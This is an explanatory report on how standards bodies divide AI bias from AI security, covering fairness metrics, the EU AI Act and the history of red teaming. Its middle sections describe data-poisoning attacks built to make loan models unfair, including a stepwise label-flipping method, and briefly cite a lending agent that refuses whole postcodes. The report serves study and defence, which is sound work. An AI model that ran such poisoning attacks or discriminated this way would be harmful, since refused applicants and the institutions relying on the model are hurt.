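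Managing bias does not always make a system fair in NIST's sense. A model's predictions may be roughly balanced between demographic groups while people with disabilities cannot use the system. The characteristics can also conflict. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy may make a model less accurate, which can affect decisions about fairness. NIST recommended resolving such conflicts openly and according to the values at stake, but did not rank the characteristics.

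The framework is voluntary, and organisations may apply only parts of it. A bank could follow all of the security guidance and skip fairness without violating the framework, so listing the two as equals does not guarantee them equal attention. The equal listing may also change, since NIST is now revising the framework on White House orders.

### ISO/IEC's division of labour

ISO and IEC divided the same subjects between two subcommittees of their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. Subcommittee 42, which is responsible for artificial intelligence, handles bias. Subcommittee 27, named "Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection", handles privacy. It is also drafting a guide to privacy risks in AI systems, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091*.

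Subcommittee 42 came closest to calling bias a threat in TR 24028, a technical report on trustworthiness that was its first survey of the field. The report (ISO/IEC, 2020) put bias in a chapter headed "Vulnerabilities, threats and challenges", but only two of the chapter's main headings contain the word "threats", one for security and one for privacy. The security section covers data poisoning, adversarial attacks, model stealing and attacks on hardware. Bias has its own heading immediately after these two, followed by unpredictability, opaqueness and a series of engineering problems. The chapter's structure doesn't show whether bias is a vulnerability or a challenge, but it is evidently not one of the "AI specific security threats".

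The skewed loan records seem to meet the report's definition of a threat, but a refused loan does not normally meet its definition of harm. The definition of a threat follows the 2014 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, which requires no attacker, and adds individuals to those who may be harmed. The definition of harm comes from Guide 51. Fairness is also missing from the report's examples of trustworthiness characteristics, which include security, privacy, safety and usability, though the list is only illustrative. NIST gave fairness a much clearer place three years later.

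A second technical report, TR 24027 (ISO/IEC, 2021), deals entirely with bias and traces unwanted bias to human thinking, data and engineering decisions. Its headings include confirmation bias, unrepresentative samples and the choice of algorithm. The report's stated aim is to treat "bias-related vulnerabilities", where "vulnerabilities" is a security term applied to a problem without an attacker.

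TR 24027 also covers ways to measure fairness, which the security catalogues lack. In the loan case, four of its measures would work as follows:

- **Demographic parity** requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants from each group.
- **Equality of opportunity** requires it to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants from each group.
- **Predictive equality** requires it to approve the same share of applicants who would default.
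- **Equalized odds** requires both equality of opportunity and predictive equality.

These measures can give conflicting results, and someone has to decide which one matters because calculation can't settle it. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 80 in the first group are creditworthy but only 60 in the second. The model approves 90% of the creditworthy applicants and 10% of the others in both groups. This meets equalized odds but fails demographic parity, because the model approves 74 people from the first group and 58 from the second.

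The loan model as described fails equality of opportunity, because it refuses creditworthy members of one group more often. Proving this may be difficult, because the bank does not know which of the people it refused would have repaid, whereas it can check demographic parity from its decisions alone. None of the measures depends on why the gap arose. Skewed records, poisoned data and an agent's postcode rule could all produce the same figures. A fairness test can therefore detect a problem that no search for attackers would find, but the bank cannot learn from it whether it has been attacked.

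Subcommittee 42 followed the two reports with more practical documents. *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 12791:2024*, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted in 2024, describes techniques for reducing unwanted bias in models that sort cases into classes or predict numbers, and it covers the whole life of a system. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes by which an organisation governs its use of AI. It is the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, and an organisation can seek certification to either. Both standards apply to the organisation, not to a particular model, so a certificate would not show that the bank's lending was fair or secure.

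### ISO/IEC 27090 and the word "failures"

Subcommittee 27's main document on AI security is ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*. Work on it began in 2022, and it came out on 14 October 2026. According to ISO/IEC (2026), it explains the consequences of security threats specific to AI systems and describes "how to detect and mitigate such threats". It applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI.

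As late as January 2025, the AI Standards Hub listed the project under its earlier title, *Guidance for addressing security threats and failures in artificial intelligence systems*. ISO/IEC (2025) removed "failures" from the title of the draft that went out for a vote but left it in the scope. After voting closed in July 2025, ISO/IEC revised both the title and the scope to use "threats and compromises", as recorded in a later catalogue entry. The German title of the final draft that ISO/IEC (2026) circulated in June still contained *Fehlern* (errors or faults), presumably left over from the old wording.

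A failure can happen by itself, but a compromise usually implies that somebody has broken in or tampered with something. On paper, then, the committee's new title excludes accidents. The change may simply make the title more accurate, because even the 2024 committee draft mentioned failures only once in its scope, and the next sentence offered help only with "security threats", as the ISO/IEC entry shows.

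Those contents are mostly attacks. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary by the specialist firm IsecT, counts at least a dozen, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page on each. It criticises the standard for "largely disregarding" accidents such as design flaws and bugs, and for concentrating on dangers to the owner of an AI system at the expense of users and third parties. Subcommittee 27's own risk guide, ISO/IEC 27005, includes unintentional human causes, so the committee's AI standard is narrower in practice than its general vocabulary allows. ISO/IEC 27090 clearly covers the poisoned loan data but not the skewed records or the agent's postcode rule, although the refused applicants are third parties in all three versions.

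### Two meanings of cybersecurity in Europe

European standards committees have a similar division, backed by the EU's AI Act. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, examined this division in March 2023, when the Act was still a draft, in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023). The report distinguishes two meanings of cybersecurity. The narrow one is protection against attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system's components, data and processes. The broad one adds features of trustworthiness, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and transparency.

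At the time, each meaning roughly matched a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. JTC 13, on cybersecurity, covered the narrow meaning and adapted standards from subcommittee 27. JTC 21, on AI, covered the broad one and drew on subcommittee 42. Even the broad meaning did not explicitly include fairness. Bias appeared under data quality, where Bezombes and colleagues recommended procedures to ensure that data "do not contain biases" and that nobody has poisoned them or mislabelled them, deliberately or by accident. Their example of bias was a collection of faces that leaves out people with certain traits.

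The AI Act, which became law in 2024, separates bias in data from cybersecurity. Article 10, on data governance, applies to high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or damage fundamental rights, and take steps to correct them. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity clause concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance.

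The separation is not perfect, because Article 15 also requires providers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning takes in its own biased outputs as new data. But this requirement falls under robustness, not cybersecurity, and applies even when there is no attacker.

Two draft standards follow the Act's division. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, defines its subject as resilience against "malicious third parties". It acknowledges that attacks can harm fundamental rights, but adds that it does not replace requirements on data governance or the protection of those rights. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18283*, on managing bias, covers bias in data and bias from algorithmic factors such as design choices, which might include the agent's postcode rule. JTC 21 is writing both drafts, but in separate working groups. The bias standard belongs to a group on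 engineering aspects, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18283:2026* (2026), and the cybersecurity standard to a group on joint cybersecurity work.

The division has legal consequences for a bank. The draft Act that Bezombes and colleagues examined allowed a provider to show that it met the cybersecurity requirements with a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme, but the certificate would not show that it met the rules on data bias. A bank with skewed records could therefore meet the cybersecurity requirements in full and still break the law.

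### One framework or separate committees

The case for a single framework is largely that the same data checks help against both poisoning and bias. Both require checking where records came from, who changed them and whom they leave out, so two committees may write rules for the same procedure. Bezombes and colleagues considered it "inefficient and even counterproductive" to have competing security and AI standards for a property such as robustness. They also pointed out that requirements can conflict, since publishing more about how a system works may help attackers.

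A unified framework would also suit the way problems are discovered. The bank may first notice a gap in approval rates without knowing whether an old habit, an intruder or an agent caused it. If the fairness and security teams follow separate standards, the fairness team may try to correct the model while poisoned records continue to arrive, and the security team may never hear about the gap.

However, fairness and security call for different skills. An expert on intrusions has no special knowledge of which fairness measure a lender should adopt, a choice that depends on values as well as evidence. A committee that had to agree on both subjects would probably take longer to finish a standard. ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years even though its scope was mostly limited to attacks.

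The record of cooperation between ISO/IEC and the European committees partly supports this. The European cybersecurity standard took its definition of a data poisoning attack from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, with only small changes. But JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, citing "the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), a trade union publication. Standards bodies seem to share definitions of attacks more easily than judgements about acceptable risk. TS 12791, the specification on bias that Europe adopted from ISO/IEC, is an exception, but it offers techniques and does not set a limit on acceptable bias.

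*Standardised bias?*, an article on the AI Act, doubts that leaving such decisions to standards bodies is feasible or legitimate, and raises concerns about fundamental rights. Moving responsibility for fairness to a security committee would not answer this objection, and would give the decision to people with less relevant expertise.

Separate committees therefore seem better, provided they share terms and rules for data. ENISA's recommendations are similar. Bezombes and colleagues called for a "unified approach" but did not propose merging the committees. They recommended a common terminology and formal liaisons, so that AI standards on subjects such as data quality would take security into account. They did not recommend that security standards take bias into account. A bank that followed their advice would check its fairness data for signs of an attack, but its security team would still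 have no instruction to report a gap between groups if it found no attacker.

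## Whether bias can be a security vulnerability

OWASP and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) both went further than ENISA in 2025. OWASP published a testing guide that includes tests for biased and toxic output, and the BSI published a white paper on how bias can weaken a system's security. Both documents treat bias as part of security work even when nobody has attacked the system, but neither shows that every bias is a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that a threat can exploit or trigger. Researchers have provided stronger evidence of the connection by building attacks that deliberately make a model unfair. The main difficulty is that fairness has several definitions, and a model often cannot satisfy all of them.

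### The OWASP AI Testing Guide

OWASP (2025) released version 1 of the AI Testing Guide on 26 November and called it the first open, community-driven standard for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy. OWASP concludes that security "is not sufficient" and that trustworthiness "is the real objective", because AI systems fail "for reasons that go far beyond security". Its examples include bias and fairness failures, false output and misalignment, but also prompt injection and data poisoning, which are security problems.

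OWASP divides the guide's 32 tests into four series, for a system's application, model, infrastructure and data. Testing for Content Bias (AITG-APP-10) and Testing for Toxic Output (AITG-APP-12) are in the application series with Testing for Prompt Injection (AITG-APP-01). Each version of the loan case also matches a test's title: Dataset Diversity and Coverage for the skewed records, Poisoned Training Sets for the false defaults, and Goal Alignment for the agent that refuses whole postcodes.

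The guide's chapter on threat modeling comes close to calling bias a threat. One of its files is named "Identify_RAI_threats", and RAI is a common abbreviation for "responsible AI". However, as the training company Practical DevSecOps explains, the guide divides trustworthiness into security, privacy and responsible AI, and bias and toxicity belong to responsible AI. OWASP seems to use the word "threat" for problems that it does not classify as security.

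Other OWASP documents give bias a smaller role. The AI Security Verification Standard has 191 requirements for checking that an AI system is secure, but none of its 12 chapter titles mentions bias or fairness. OWASP leaves governance to NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. In the AI Exchange, OWASP's online guide to AI security, *General controls* lists "unwanted bias" with error and manipulation as risks that come from data. Another page, *Input threats*, advises teams to watch for signs of a cybersecurity incident, including a malfunctioning model, and refers them to bias testing. A bank's security team would therefore have a reason to check the gap between groups, but mainly as a possible sign of tampering with the model.

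### The BSI white paper

The BSI white paper, by Jonas Ditz and Elmar Lichtmeß, came out in German on 24 July 2025. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection site, the paper describes bias as unequal and consequently discriminatory treatment of users or companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published white paper on bias in Artificial Intelligence* reports that the paper covers 11 types of bias and that BSI wants organisations to put specific people in charge of the problem. The recommendations are not binding.

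BSI warns that bias can lead to claims for damages, disrupt a business and endanger IT security. CADE's *Germany’s cybersecurity agency warns of hidden dangers in biased AI systems* summarizes the argument in English as "Bias can create predictable vulnerabilities in AI behavior". The paper connects bias to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and describes how attackers can use an existing bias to extract sensitive data from a model.

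Its clearest example is a face recognition system that controls access to a building. If the system often misidentifies people from certain ethnic groups, it may lock out authorized employees, which is a failure of availability. It may also admit strangers. If it wrongly accepts one impostor in 10,000 from most groups but one in 500 from a particular group, an intruder who knows this can recruit an accomplice from that group. The bias is then a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, because an attacker can exploit it.

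Some experimental evidence also supports treating bias as a security vulnerability. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) tested commonly used models and found that some parts of a population were more susceptible than others to two well-known attacks, a difference it called "robustness bias". People in the more susceptible parts are less protected, so the difference affects both fairness and security.

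But the face recognition system is insecure because it admits impostors, not because it treats groups differently. If it accepted one impostor in 500 from every group, it would be fairer and less secure. In lending, a fraudster who knew that the bank's model favoured certain postcodes could give a false address. The bank could prevent this by checking addresses, but that would not help the creditworthy applicants the model refuses. BSI's argument therefore covers biases that people can exploit to harm the system, but leaves out many that harm only the people it judges.

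### How attackers can poison fairness

The case for treating fairness as a security concern is stronger when an attacker tries to make a system less fair. One measure of the damage is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates.

Suppose all group A's applicants live in the north of a city and all group B's live in the south. The bank's model sorts past borrowers by area and income, and approves an applicant if at least 80% of past borrowers in the same category repaid. In each area, 50 of every 100 applicants have high incomes, 30 have middle incomes and 20 have low incomes. The bank has records of 100 past borrowers in each category. In both areas, 95 of the high-income borrowers repaid, as did 85 of the middle-income borrowers and 60 of the low-income borrowers. The model therefore approves 80 of every 100 applicants from each area, so the gap between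 the two groups' approval rates is zero.

An outsider now adds ten false defaults to the records of middle-income borrowers in the south. The repayment rate in that category falls from 85 out of 100 to 85 out of 110, or about 77%, so the model refuses all 30 applicants in it. The model still approves 80 applicants in the north but only 50 in the south, and the gap is now 30 percentage points. The outsider needed only ten records in a file of 600. This example places the middle-income category close to the cut-off, but real attacks also work by placing records where they shift the boundary between approval and refusal.

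Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, automated the search for such records. Applied to lending, their method works like this:

1. The attacker picks a record at random and flips its label, for example from "repaid" to "defaulted".
2. The attacker trains a model on data that include this record and scores the result on clean records. The score rises as the model refuses more people from the disadvantaged group and approves more from the advantaged one.
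3. The attacker calculates how a small change to the record, such as a higher income, would alter the trained model and therefore the score.
4. The attacker changes the record in the direction that raises the score, but keeps every value within the range found in real data.
5. When further changes bring almost no gain, the attacker keeps the record and can start on another.

Solans and colleagues aimed to lower the ratio between the two groups' approval rates. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, this ratio should be at least 0.8. In the example above, it falls from 1 to 0.625.

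The researchers tested the attack on artificial data and on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 Florida offenders used to predict who will be rearrested within two years. The attack made the models less fair and modestly reduced their accuracy, whereas an ordinary poisoning attack, aimed at accuracy, had much less effect on fairness. The attacker did not need to see the bank's model or data, because a substitute model trained on similar data was enough. However, once poisoned records exceeded about 20%, this version of the attack became erratic and reduced accuracy so much that the target would probably notice. An attack designed for logistic regression also worked well on some other types of model but had a weaker effect on decision trees and random forests.

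Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* that someone might bias loan decisions for profit, or make a government agency's model look unfair to discredit it. They designed two kinds of attack. In an anchoring attack, the attacker chooses a real person as a target and adds false records similar to that person's, with the same group but the opposite label. For example, the attacker adds records of people who defaulted but otherwise resemble a good borrower from the disadvantaged group, and records of people who repaid but otherwise resemble a bad borrower from the advantaged group. In an influence attack, the attacker searches for records that increase a mathematical measure of how strongly the model's decisions depend on group membership.

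Mehrabi and colleagues tested both attacks on COMPAS, a drug-use dataset and a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, measuring fairness by gender. The influence attack did the most damage to fairness. The anchoring attack was faster and subtler, which would suit an attacker who wanted the bank to keep trusting its model. Some tests assumed a very powerful attacker who could add as many false records as there were real ones.

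*On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tests an attack in which the attacker can only choose which genuine records to add to the training data, up to a tenth of the size of the clean set. This limit is realistic for an insider who cannot invent loan applications but can decide which ones go into the file. The target was a model trained to satisfy equalized odds, which covers two error rates. The table gives the larger of the two differences in these rates between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, measured on new cases.

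| Fairness rule during training | Gap without an attack | Gap after the strongest attack using genuine records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Gap of at most 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Gap of at most 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| No gap | 0.07 | 0.53 |

After the attack, the models trained to be fair were less fair than the model with no fairness rule, and the strictest rule gave the worst result. A fairness rule makes each record from a small group count for more, since the model has to perform equally well on that group. The attacker exploited this by choosing mostly Black defendants with the less common label, the smallest category in the data. Satisfying the rule on these unusual cases made the model less accurate on everyone else, and its fairness on the training data did not carry over to new people.

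The experiment's assumptions favored the attacker, who knew the clean data and the fairness rule. Chang and colleagues had also moved the hardest cases out of the clean data and into the pool from which the attacker chose. They designed the attack to reduce accuracy, so the loss of fairness was an additional effect. But the result should worry a security team, because the attack can look like historical discrimination or careless sampling. In the loan case, somebody could produce the skewed records without adding any false entries, by deliberately leaving good borrowers from one group out of the file.

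These experiments show that an attacker can damage a model's fairness, and Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that assessments of robustness should include it. In each case, however, the attacker exploits poor control over the training data and bias is the resulting damage, so the experiments don't show that bias is a vulnerability. In BSI's access system, by contrast, bias is the weakness and unauthorised entry is the damage.

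### Conflicting measures of fairness

A vulnerability also presupposes a specification of what the system should do, which the weakness allows the system to violate. If only loan officers may read applicants' salaries, a stranger who reads them has clearly broken that rule, and a programmer can fix the flaw that let the stranger in. With fairness, it's often unclear which rule the system should follow.

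The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2016 that some common rules conflict. Her argument uses four quantities, which have the following meanings for a loan model:

- The **base rate** (p) is the share of a group's applicants who would repay.
- The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who would repay.
- The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model refuses.
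- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of applicants who would default but whom the model approves, out of all those who would default.

For any model that approves at least some creditworthy applicants, these quantities satisfy

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose half of group A would repay a loan, but only 30% of group B would. In both groups, 80% of the applicants the bank approves would repay (a PPV of 0.8), and the bank rejects 20% of those who would repay (an FNR of 0.2). For 1,000 applicants from each group, the numbers are as follows.

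| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 300 |
| Would repay, and approved | 400 | 240 |
| Would default, but approved | 100 | 60 |
| PPV | 400/500 = 0.80 | 240/300 = 0.80 |
| FNR | 100/500 = 0.20 | 60/300 = 0.20 |
| FPR | 100/500 = 0.20 | 60/700 ≈ 0.086 |

Group A applicants who would default are more than twice as likely to get a loan as those in group B. The model satisfies equality of opportunity but not predictive equality, two of the measures in ISO/IEC's report on bias. It also fails demographic parity, because it approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

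No patch can remove this conflict, because the formula follows from counting people and does not depend on how the model works. The bank could raise group B's false positive rate to 0.20 and keep the same false negative rate, but 140 of the group's 380 approved applicants would then default, lowering its PPV to about 0.63. It could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 0.086 and keep the PPV at 0.8, but it would have to refuse about two thirds of group A's creditworthy applicants. The bank can equalise all three rates only if the two groups repay at the same rate or the model never approves anyone who would default. Chang and colleagues mention a similar result by Kleinberg and others, which shows that when base rates differ, a model cannot have both equal calibration (roughly, a score that means the same thing in every group) and equal false positive and false negative rates.

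Fairness measures can disagree even when groups have equal base rates. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, proved that a model can have no demographic parity gap and still have any possible gap in equality of opportunity. In an extreme example, two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of them creditworthy. A model that approved the 50 creditworthy applicants in the first group and the 50 who were not creditworthy in the second would satisfy demographic parity but refuse every creditworthy applicant in the second group.

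### Choosing one measure as policy

An organisation can argue that it only needs to choose one measure of fairness, set a limit and test against it. Security depends on similar choices. Reading a salary file, for example, is unauthorised only because somebody has written a policy restricting who may read it. If a bank decides that its approval rates must meet the four-fifths rule, its testers can check this as objectively as they check a password rule.

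IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, has published a testing kit in which it tells organisations to identify the relevant risks and set thresholds before testing for bias in decision making. They can test for bias by, for example, comparing outcomes between groups or changing details of a case to see whether the decision changes.

This answers the objection that fairness has no specification, but the choice of measure can decide the result. The model in the table above passes tests of equal PPV and equality of opportunity. It fails the four-fifths rule, because 30% divided by 50% is 0.6, less than the required 0.8. A bank could therefore choose a measure that its model already satisfies, while the refused applicants might have chosen another. Password rules can also favour one party, but here the whole dispute is about how the bank should treat different groups, so the choice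 needs more justification than a security team can provide.

Breaching a written limit also does not always amount to a vulnerability. If the skewed records push the bank's approval ratio below 0.8, the model has a defect that the bank can test for and try to correct. To call that defect a vulnerability, the bank would still have to identify a threat that could exploit or trigger it, and NIST's definitions are inconsistent about whether the skewed records involve a threat.

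### Robustness and fairness

Enforcing a fairness rule can also create a security problem. Chang and colleagues found that a model lost more accuracy under a stricter fairness rule when someone poisoned its data. When there was one poisoned record for every five clean ones, the fair models were barely more accurate than a model that always gave the same answer.

NIST's AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, warns that an AI system optimised for robustness against attacks may become less accurate and less fair, and that one optimised only for accuracy tends to be less robust and less fair. In NIST's view, organisations cannot maximise all these properties at once and may have to decide which matter most for a particular use.

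The experiments by Rivas and Frank only partly support this. They trained models on 45,222 records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then attacked them by slightly altering details such as age and working hours at prediction time. The attack aimed only to cause errors, but it also widened the demographic parity gap between men and women. Robust training, which uses altered examples, prevented most of the increase. A third model combined robust training with a limit on the gap. The table gives the results for logistic regression. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else.

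| Training | Gap without an attack (points) | Gap under attack (points) | Balanced accuracy without an attack | Balanced accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.95 | 23.85 | 76.45% | 64.12% |
| Robust | 18.48 | 19.18 | 74.02% | 71.88% |
| Robust, with a limit on the gap | 9.13 | 9.17 | 69.14% | 67.30% |

Robust training protected the model from the attack but left the original gap almost unchanged. A bank that hardened its loan model this way could make the same unfair decisions more reliably. Limiting the gap cut it by about half, and the model was still more accurate under attack than the ordinary one, so robustness and fairness are partly compatible. But the limit reduced accuracy, and stricter limits reduced it steeply. At the strictest limit, the gap under attack almost disappeared, but balanced accuracy fell to 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.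 Rivas and Frank used small classifiers, as Solans and Chang did, so their figures may not apply to large language models.

The limit also affected equality of opportunity. With robust training alone and no attack, the model's rate of correctly identifying high earners was about 17 percentage points higher for men than for women. With the limit, the rate was on average 3 points higher for women, though that difference is smaller than the variation between the three runs. The reversal was clearer in a small neural network, where the rate went from about 9 points higher for men to about 9 points higher for women. A tester who checked only demographic parity would have recorded an improvement in both models and missed the new gap.

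## Red teaming and flaw reports: how testing took in harmful output

AI companies, hackers and the US government had been using red teaming to look for harmful output for several years before OWASP's 2025 testing guide included tests for biased and toxic output. Red teaming comes from military exercises and computer security. A red team can show fairly easily that a chatbot will insult a group of people. It is less suited to showing that a model treats a group unfairly, because unfairness usually appears only in rates across many cases. One database of testers' findings accepts ethical failures as well as security flaws, but the main register of software vulnerabilities still accepts only flaws that affect security.

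### From a simulated enemy to a bad answer

The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for people who played the Soviet Union, according to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. Computer security borrowed the idea, and a security red team pursues a goal that a real intruder might have, such as stealing sensitive information or disrupting infrastructure. If the goal is to alter a bank's lending records, for example, everyone can agree afterwards on whether the team succeeded.

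With generative AI, red teaming took on a second meaning. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that testers still look for security holes, but also try to provoke a model into hateful, pornographic, biased or incorrect answers. They do so because users might get the same answers "either intentionally or inadvertently". In an early project, the AI company Anthropic instructed several hundred crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and published a dataset of 38,961 of their attacks.

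Some security specialists think red teaming became too narrow when it was applied to AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking about a whole plan, and criticizes AI teams for concentrating on technical vulnerabilities in models. Microsoft's team, however, imitates real attacks on complete systems and uses one threat model for both safety and security risks, according to its paper *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025).

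### Executive Order 14110

President Biden adopted the wider meaning in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Its examples were "harmful or discriminatory outputs from an AI system", unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and potential risks from misuse.

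Only the last of the order's examples implies ill will. The order described red teams as using adversarial methods "most often", so the test did not have to imitate an attack. In *AI hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy contrasted this with traditional definitions, including one from NIST, which centre on imitating attacks against an organisation's security. The order came closer to calling discrimination a vulnerability than NIST's risk framework had. But the order's definition does not distinguish flaws from vulnerabilities, so a discriminatory output may have counted only as a flaw.

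The order also required the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, to develop guidelines for red-teaming tests. Feffer and colleagues found the definition too vague to guide such tests, because it did not specify which behaviours a team should look for, who should take part or how to report the results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House confirmed in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The definition lost its official status, but companies had adopted red teaming before the order and could continue without it.

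### Twitter's bounty for bias

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In 2021, Twitter used the same format to look for bias. Users had noticed that its image-cropping algorithm tended to choose white faces over Black ones, and the company's own study confirmed that the algorithm did not treat everyone equally.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, had thought of the contest three years earlier at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021). Anyone with an account on the bounty platform HackerOne could enter from 30 July to 6 August, Twitter announced in *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021). Participants received the code for the model that predicted which part of a picture people would look at first.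 The prizes came to $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led first-ever bug bounty AI bias* (2021).

The entries covered much more than race. The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) names three of the other biases in its title. Another entrant, in the *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, ran the algorithm on photographs with income labels and found that it favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects. The entrant could test for a pattern across a dataset because Twitter had released the code.

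The contest showed that outsiders can find biases a company has missed. But Twitter risked little by holding it, because the company had begun in May to show standard photographs uncropped and so was already using the model less. A bank would risk more by publishing a loan model still in use, since fraudsters could study it too.

### The DEF CON exercise of 2023

Red teaming for harmful output reached a much larger public two years later, in August 2023, when 2,244 people at DEF CON tested language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. They exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the models, according to the organisers' announcement, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The White House supported the event. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, White House official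 Alan Mislove (2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind.

Each participant had 50 minutes at a time to attempt any of 21 challenges. Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) give three examples in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*. One was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, a traditional breach of confidentiality. Another was to make it assert that people of a certain group are less valuable than others. The third was to make it claim a qualification it could not have, such as a therapist's licence. The organisers scored all three in the same competition.

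Every challenge drew more than 1,000 submissions. The credit card challenge drew more than 2,000, and over 1,000 of them succeeded. Judges accepted about half of all submissions. Participants chose which conversations to submit, so the acceptance rate does not measure how often the models failed. A model that produced a forbidden sentence once in a thousand attempts could still yield a winning entry.

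The fixed list of challenges also prevented participants from discovering problems that nobody had thought of. Some participants felt that the exercise therefore did not count as red teaming.

### Single outputs and contested harms

Friedler and colleagues observed the event and concluded that red teaming works best when everyone can agree that a team has found a flaw. People can agree that a revealed card number is a flaw, but they often cannot agree that an output is unfair, because they define fairness differently. Red teaming also cannot serve as a seal of approval, because it covers only the tests that someone thought to run.

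Feffer and colleagues reached a similar view after examining six exercises, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and the DEF CON event. Each exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But testers with little time tended to return to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, which could leave harder subjects untested. None of the exercises led a company to withhold its model. Feffer and colleagues warned that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater".

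They also surveyed 104 research papers and sorted them by the kind of risk studied. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms that people agree on, such as leaks of private information or help with phishing. By this count, most research called red teaming had moved away from the problems that security teams traditionally handle.

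People disagree about which outputs are harmful, so it matters who decides. Gillespie and colleagues compare red teaming with early social media moderation, when companies relied on their own engineers and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. Red teams have likewise had to invent their own lists of harms, and companies rarely explain how those harms were chosen. Choosing testers from a wider range of people would help, but they would still need a way to measure unfairness.

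The DEF CON challenge to make a model say that some people are less valuable than others worked because the rule behind it forbids every such statement, so one example proves a breach. A single refusal by a loan model can't prove unfairness in this way, because the unfairness lies in how often the model refuses members of one group compared with another.

### The number of trials

Suppose a tester sends a loan model pairs of applications that are identical except that one applicant's name suggests group A and the other's suggests group B. The model approves only the group A application in 10% of the pairs, approves only the group B application in 5%, and gives both the same answer in 85%. Group A's approval rate is therefore five percentage points higher.

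A tester can learn very little from a single pair. It will probably show no difference, and it has a 5% chance of showing one in the opposite direction to the model's overall gap. A tester who keeps going until the model approves A and refuses B will need 10 pairs on average. But a model with no overall gap, which favoured each group in 7.5% of pairs, would produce the same result after about 13, and a screenshot of the two decisions would look equally damning in either case.

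To detect the gap reliably, the tester needs enough pairs for the difference to stand out from chance. A standard approximation for paired trials gives the number as

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − g²))² / g²

g is the gap and d is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The results for a gap of five points (g = 0.05) are below.

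| Pairs where only A is approved | Pairs where only B is approved | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 10% | 5% | 469 |
| 15% | 10% | 783 |

In the middle case, the tester has to submit 938 applications. Someone typing by hand in a 50-minute slot at DEF CON would have about three seconds for each. A script could easily submit them all, so outsiders could still do this testing, but not through occasional manual attacks.

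More trials do not help if the tester varies the wrong detail. In the third version of the loan case, the agent refuses everyone from certain postcodes. If the tester changed only the name, the decision would be the same in every pair and she would find no gap. She would have to vary the postcode as well or compare real applicants. With approval rates of 50% and 45%, she would need about 1,565 real applicants from each group under the same assumptions.

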